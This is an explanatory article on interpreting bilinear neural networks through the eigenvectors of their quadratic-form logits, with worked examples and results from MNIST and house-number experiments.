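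The matrix in brackets has one entry for every pair of pixels, so the logit scores pairs of pixels rather than single ones. Since $x_1 x_2$ equals $x_2 x_1$, only the average of the two matching entries matters. The matrix can therefore be made symmetric without changing any logit:

$$z_k = x^\top Q_k\, x, \qquad Q_k = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j V_{kj} \bigl( u_j w_j^\top + w_j u_j^\top \bigr).$$

An expression of this kind is a quadratic form. For example, suppose a two-pixel network has the hidden units $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, with output weights 1.5 and −0.5. Its logit is $x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, which corresponds to

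$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

### Why the best image is an eigenvector

An eigenvector of $Q$ is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips but does not turn, so $Qq = \lambda q$, where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1. In terms of these, the logit is

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

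If the image has norm 1, the squares $(q_i \cdot x)^2$ add up to 1, so the logit is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Its maximum is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, reached when all the weight is on $q_1$, so the maximizing image is $\pm q_1$. For a norm of $\rho$, the maximizing image is $\pm\rho q_1$ and its logit is $\rho^2 \lambda_1$.

The example matrix has the eigenvector (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue 3 and the eigenvector (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −1. The highest logit for an input of norm 1 is therefore 3. Both (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71) give this logit, because reversing the sign of every pixel leaves all the products of pixels unchanged.

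Gradient ascent finds the same answer. Starting from (1, 0), with a step size of 0.1 and the image rescaled to norm 1 after each step, it raises the logit from 1 to 2.20, 2.76 and 2.94. There are no lower local maxima, because at any eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue, tilting the image towards $q_1$ raises the logit. A bilinear network is therefore good for testing search code, because the investigator knows what the code should return.

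This use of eigenvectors is older than the digit experiments. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, applied it to a model of cells in the visual cortex, where they wanted the equivalent of a preferred stimulus. They also solved the harder case with a linear term,

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} x^\top H x + f \cdot x + c,$$

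which arises in a bilinear layer with biases. The best image then generally has the form $(\lambda I - H)^{-1} f$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a number above the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The norm of this image falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows, so a simple one-number search finds the value that gives the required norm.

If the logit has a linear term, the maximizing image depends on the norm allowed. When $2x_1 - x_2$ is added to the example logit, the best image is about (0.09, −0.03) at norm 0.1 and about (0.86, 0.51) at norm 1, so the second pixel changes from negative to positive. Berkes and Wiskott usually set the norm to the average norm of the inputs, as Erhan and colleagues did. They warn that the best stimulus can still be atypical, and that an output far outside the normal range is a sign of this.

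### What the digit eigenvectors look like

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), gives the clearest accuracy figures. They trained a network with one bilinear layer and no biases on MNIST. It classified 98.05% of held-out digits correctly, or 98.34% when they added random noise to the input of every layer during training. The ReLU network in the TensorFlow tutorial reached 97.8%, so the multiplication does not seem to reduce accuracy on digits.

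Each digit in this network has 300 eigenvectors, but most have eigenvalues near zero. Keeping only the ten with the largest eigenvalues, positive or negative, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The pictures for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resemble whole digits, while those for 4 and 5 emphasize parts.

The leading eigenvectors are also similar across training runs. Pearce and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top eigenvector, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score near 0.

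These pictures are not quite maximizing images, because the researchers computed the eigenvectors after the networks' linear embedding $E$ of the pixels and then projected them back to pixels. Suppose the embedding doubles the second pixel and leaves the first alone, and the matrix after the embedding is diagonal with entries 3 and 2. Its top eigenvector corresponds to the first pixel. But in the original pixels the logit is $3x_1^2 + 8x_2^2$, so the best image of norm 1 is nonzero only in the second pixel. The top eigenvector of $E^\top Q_k E$ is the true maximizing image, and is just as easy to compute.

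In one experiment with a known answer, Pearce and colleagues trained a network to output "true" when an MNIST image closely matched a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, in which ink and background are swapped. The difference between the two logits had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target 1. This is good evidence that the method can recover what a network computes, but the task suits it unusually well because the correct output is the same for an image and its negative, much as a quadratic form has the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

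### Noise in training

Without regularization, the eigenvectors are speckled and have large values near the edges of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding noise to the training images removes most of this. The eigenvectors look more like digits as the noise gets stronger, even when it heavily distorts the training digits.

The algebra suggests why. If $n$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, the logit changes by $2x^\top Q n + n^\top Q n$, and the variance of this change is

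$$4\sigma^2 \lVert Qx \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^4 \sum_{i,l} Q_{il}^2.$$

The second term includes every entry of $Q$, even those for pixels that are blank in all digits. Fluctuating logits tend to raise the loss, so training now tends to shrink entries it would otherwise leave unchanged. Like adversarial training, this changes the classifier itself.

Other changes to training helped less. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had little effect. Shifting the training digits by up to seven pixels made the eigenvectors smoother but did not remove the marks near the edges. The main text of Pearce and colleagues' paper says that noise reduces the number of important eigenvalues, but the appendix reports that noise increases it and weight decay reduces it.

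### What one image leaves out

The top eigenvector gives the input that activation maximization is used to find, but the full set of eigenvectors determines the logit for every possible image. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a function's highest and lowest points generally aren't enough to determine its value at every input. Here the remaining eigenvectors supply the missing information, including evidence against a digit. In the two-pixel example, the image (1, 0) gets 1.5 from the first eigenvector and −0.5 from the second, for a logit of 1.

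For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different heights, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors respond to features that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. A single maximizing image would show only the first of these patterns.

The top eigenvector can also mislead when viewed alone. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated the top eigenvector for "1" were all 4s. The most negative eigenvector for "1" responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels most of the response to 4s. Someone who saw only the top eigenvector could conclude that the network confuses 1s with 4s.

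In another case, a badly drawn 5 received about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8. The negative eigenvectors lowered the logits for 6 and 8 much more than the logit for 5, so the network still classified the image correctly. The maximizing images of the ten digits would not explain this decision.

A network with readable eigenvectors can still be fooled. The top eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so Pearce and colleagues calculated masks that activate one of them without activating the others in a chosen set. A mask made from a 3-like eigenvector did not look like a 3, but adding it to test digits made the network misclassify them as 3s far more often than adding a randomly shuffled version did. For a network trained without noise, they could also build masks that changed only pixels near the edge of the image.

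### The shared part and the pixel bounds

The ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret described also affects bilinear networks. Adding $-8x_1x_2$ to all ten logits changes no prediction, but it turns the example matrix into

$$Q' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose top eigenvector is (0.71, −0.71), at right angles to the old one. Pearce and colleagues decomposed each digit's own logit, so their pictures include whatever the ten logits share. Subtracting the average of the ten matrices from $Q_k$ before computing the eigenvectors would remove this part.

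The best image for $Q'$ also depends heavily on the norm constraint. The best image of norm 1 has a logit of 3 but contains a negative pixel, which no digit image can have. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1 instead, the best images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a logit of only 1. Setting the eigenvector's negative pixel to zero gives (0.71, 0), with a logit of 0.5, so clipping the eigenvector doesn't give the best image in this range. No known method finds that image quickly for every matrix, and gradient ascent can again stop at a local maximum.

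### More layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies quantities that are already products of pixels, so the logit involves products of four pixels and no longer has a matrix $Q_k$. *Weight-based Decomposition* instead takes the eigenvectors of the last layer, treats each one as an output of the layer before, and decomposes again. The number of eigenvectors grows quickly, reaching 90,000 for each digit with 300 dimensions and two layers.

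In a two-layer MNIST network, most digits had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the last layer. For 6, the patterns behind the positive eigenvalue included sharp strokes typical of a 6, and the patterns behind the negative one included vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suggest that the vague shapes help reject digits that merely resemble a 6, but they did not test this.

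Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, extended the approach to photographs of house numbers, which are harder to classify than MNIST. Their bilinear networks were slightly less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth:

| Hidden layers | Bilinear (%) | ReLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
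| 4 | 86.5 | 88.0 |

The first two layers of the three-layer network were nearly linear, so Dooms and colleagues could take the last layer's top eigenvector for each digit and trace it back to the pixels. The resulting pictures look like typical digits, but they are not proven maxima because the tracing leaves out the small nonlinear part of the early layers. As on MNIST, the negative eigenvectors matter. For example, one for 5 shows a stroke that would close the top and turn the digit into a 9.

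### Back to ReLU networks

Most existing classifiers are not bilinear. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) used a quadratic function to approximate a ReLU network trained on MNIST. The approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial data with the same class averages and covariances as MNIST. Its top eigenvector for "3" looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps. After that, the network began to overfit and the picture became less clear.

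They also fitted a linear approximation and checked that it reflects what the ReLU network uses. Removing the approximation's four most important directions from the test images lowered the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten lowered it to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

This is useful evidence about how the network handles digits, but it doesn't give the network's maximizing image, because the approximation is accurate for digit-like inputs and a maximizing image may be far from any digit. The quadratic approximation also has a linear term, so finding its maximum requires the method of Berkes and Wiskott, not just the top eigenvector. An investigator could start gradient ascent on the original network from that maximum and see how far the search moves.

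In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) applied a nonlinear function to one of the two weighted sums before multiplying, then computed eigenvectors as if the function were not there. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of about 0.95 with those of a true bilinear network. MNIST accuracy was 97.85%, versus 97.80% for the bilinear network, so for digits the change makes the result inexact and barely improves accuracy.

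The algebra can also compare whole networks without choosing any images. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate from the weights how similar two bilinear networks' outputs are, averaged over all inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. For one digit and one layer without biases, with matrices $A$ and $B$, their measure becomes

$$s = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB) + \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A)^2}\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(B^2) + \mathrm{tr}(B)^2}},$$

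where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one test on house numbers, they continued training a network on data in which a small black diamond in the corner meant "9", whatever the digit. The measure detected the change and traced it to the output for "9", while comparisons on ordinary images missed it. It does count the part that all ten logits share, though. For the matrices $Q$ and $Q'$, which can belong to networks with identical predictions, the similarity is −0.33.
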